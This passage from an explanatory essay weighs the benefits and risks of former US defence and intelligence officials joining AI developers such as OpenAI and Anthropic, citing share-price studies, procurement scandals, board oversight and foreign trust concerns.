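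Findings differ on how much a company gains when its people enter government. Luechinger and Moser found that companies' share prices rose by 0.82 percent on the day someone connected to them received a Pentagon appointment. An earlier study they discuss found that shares of companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney did not react significantly to news about his health. Over a longer period, *Does the revolving door swing both ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found unusually good returns for companies that hired former politicians, but not for companies whose managers went into politics.

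### Whether close ties are a good thing

Even if the hires do bring companies and government closer, that might be desirable. Intelligence agencies see attacks on many organizations, while an AI developer mostly sees attacks on itself. If the NSA learns that foreign hackers have found a flaw in software that Anthropic uses, an early warning could let the company act before the hackers steal its model weights. A former official who knows both organizations can help the right person get the warning and take it seriously.

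The government needs information too. Officials whom Anthropic briefed on its Mythos model had to judge how dangerous it was and how quickly to act. Officials who have worked with such models are less likely to panic or to believe a sales pitch. They should also be better buyers, because a general who knows how often a model misidentifies a vehicle will ask for different tests from one who has only seen a demonstration. GAO also says that the Pentagon benefits from better communication with contractors that employ its former staff.

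The main argument on the other side is that people who expect to work together, or already have, are poor at supervising each other. The classic case is Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who agreed to pay Boeing an inflated price for tanker aircraft and passed it a competitor's confidential information in return for a job. In 2017, a Pentagon employee worked on a huge cloud-computing contract while seeking a job at Amazon, which was competing for it. GAO reports that the Pentagon's inspector general later found that he had hidden the job talks and made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

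Such cases seem rare. GAO mentions only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade, but the inspector general does not count alleged or confirmed violations, so the real number could be much higher. Most of the harm may also come from legal conduct. An official who hopes to earn $500,000 at OpenAI in two years can ask its executives slightly easier questions without breaking any law.

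Connected directors may also weaken supervision inside the company. The research on political risk found that some accounting figures that managers can adjust varied more after such directors joined, which CLS Blue Sky Blog treats as a sign of weaker monitoring by the board. That evidence concerns accounting rather than AI safety, but Nakasone sits on the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. If OpenAI valued him mainly for his standing in Washington, it might be content with a director who rarely objects.

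The two sides' aims are partly compatible. A law could require agencies and developers to share warnings without anyone changing jobs, and officials could learn about AI by testing models at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards. Hiring is quicker and also covers information that nobody thought to put in a formal agreement. Because that information is shared outside any agreement, it is harder for outsiders to check.

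Close ties could also make people abroad trust American developers less. There is no well-documented case of a foreign government or large foreign customer leaving an AI developer because of one of these hires. The nearest precedents concern surveillance. In 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, the German government decided to end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing the relations between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of Section 702, the surveillance law that Nakasone later defended.

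Those decisions were reactions to American surveillance and surveillance law, which would apply to OpenAI whoever sat on its board. Having a former NSA director on the board does make foreign customers more likely to think of that law. That might worry a hospital in Munich, while a defense ministry in Warsaw might find a former US Army secretary reassuring. OpenAI evidently hopes for the second reaction, since it hired Driscoll with a particular focus on allies. Worried customers have some alternatives. The Next Web notes that Helsing, a European defense company, has partnered with the French developer Mistral on military AI, although the most capable models still come from American companies.
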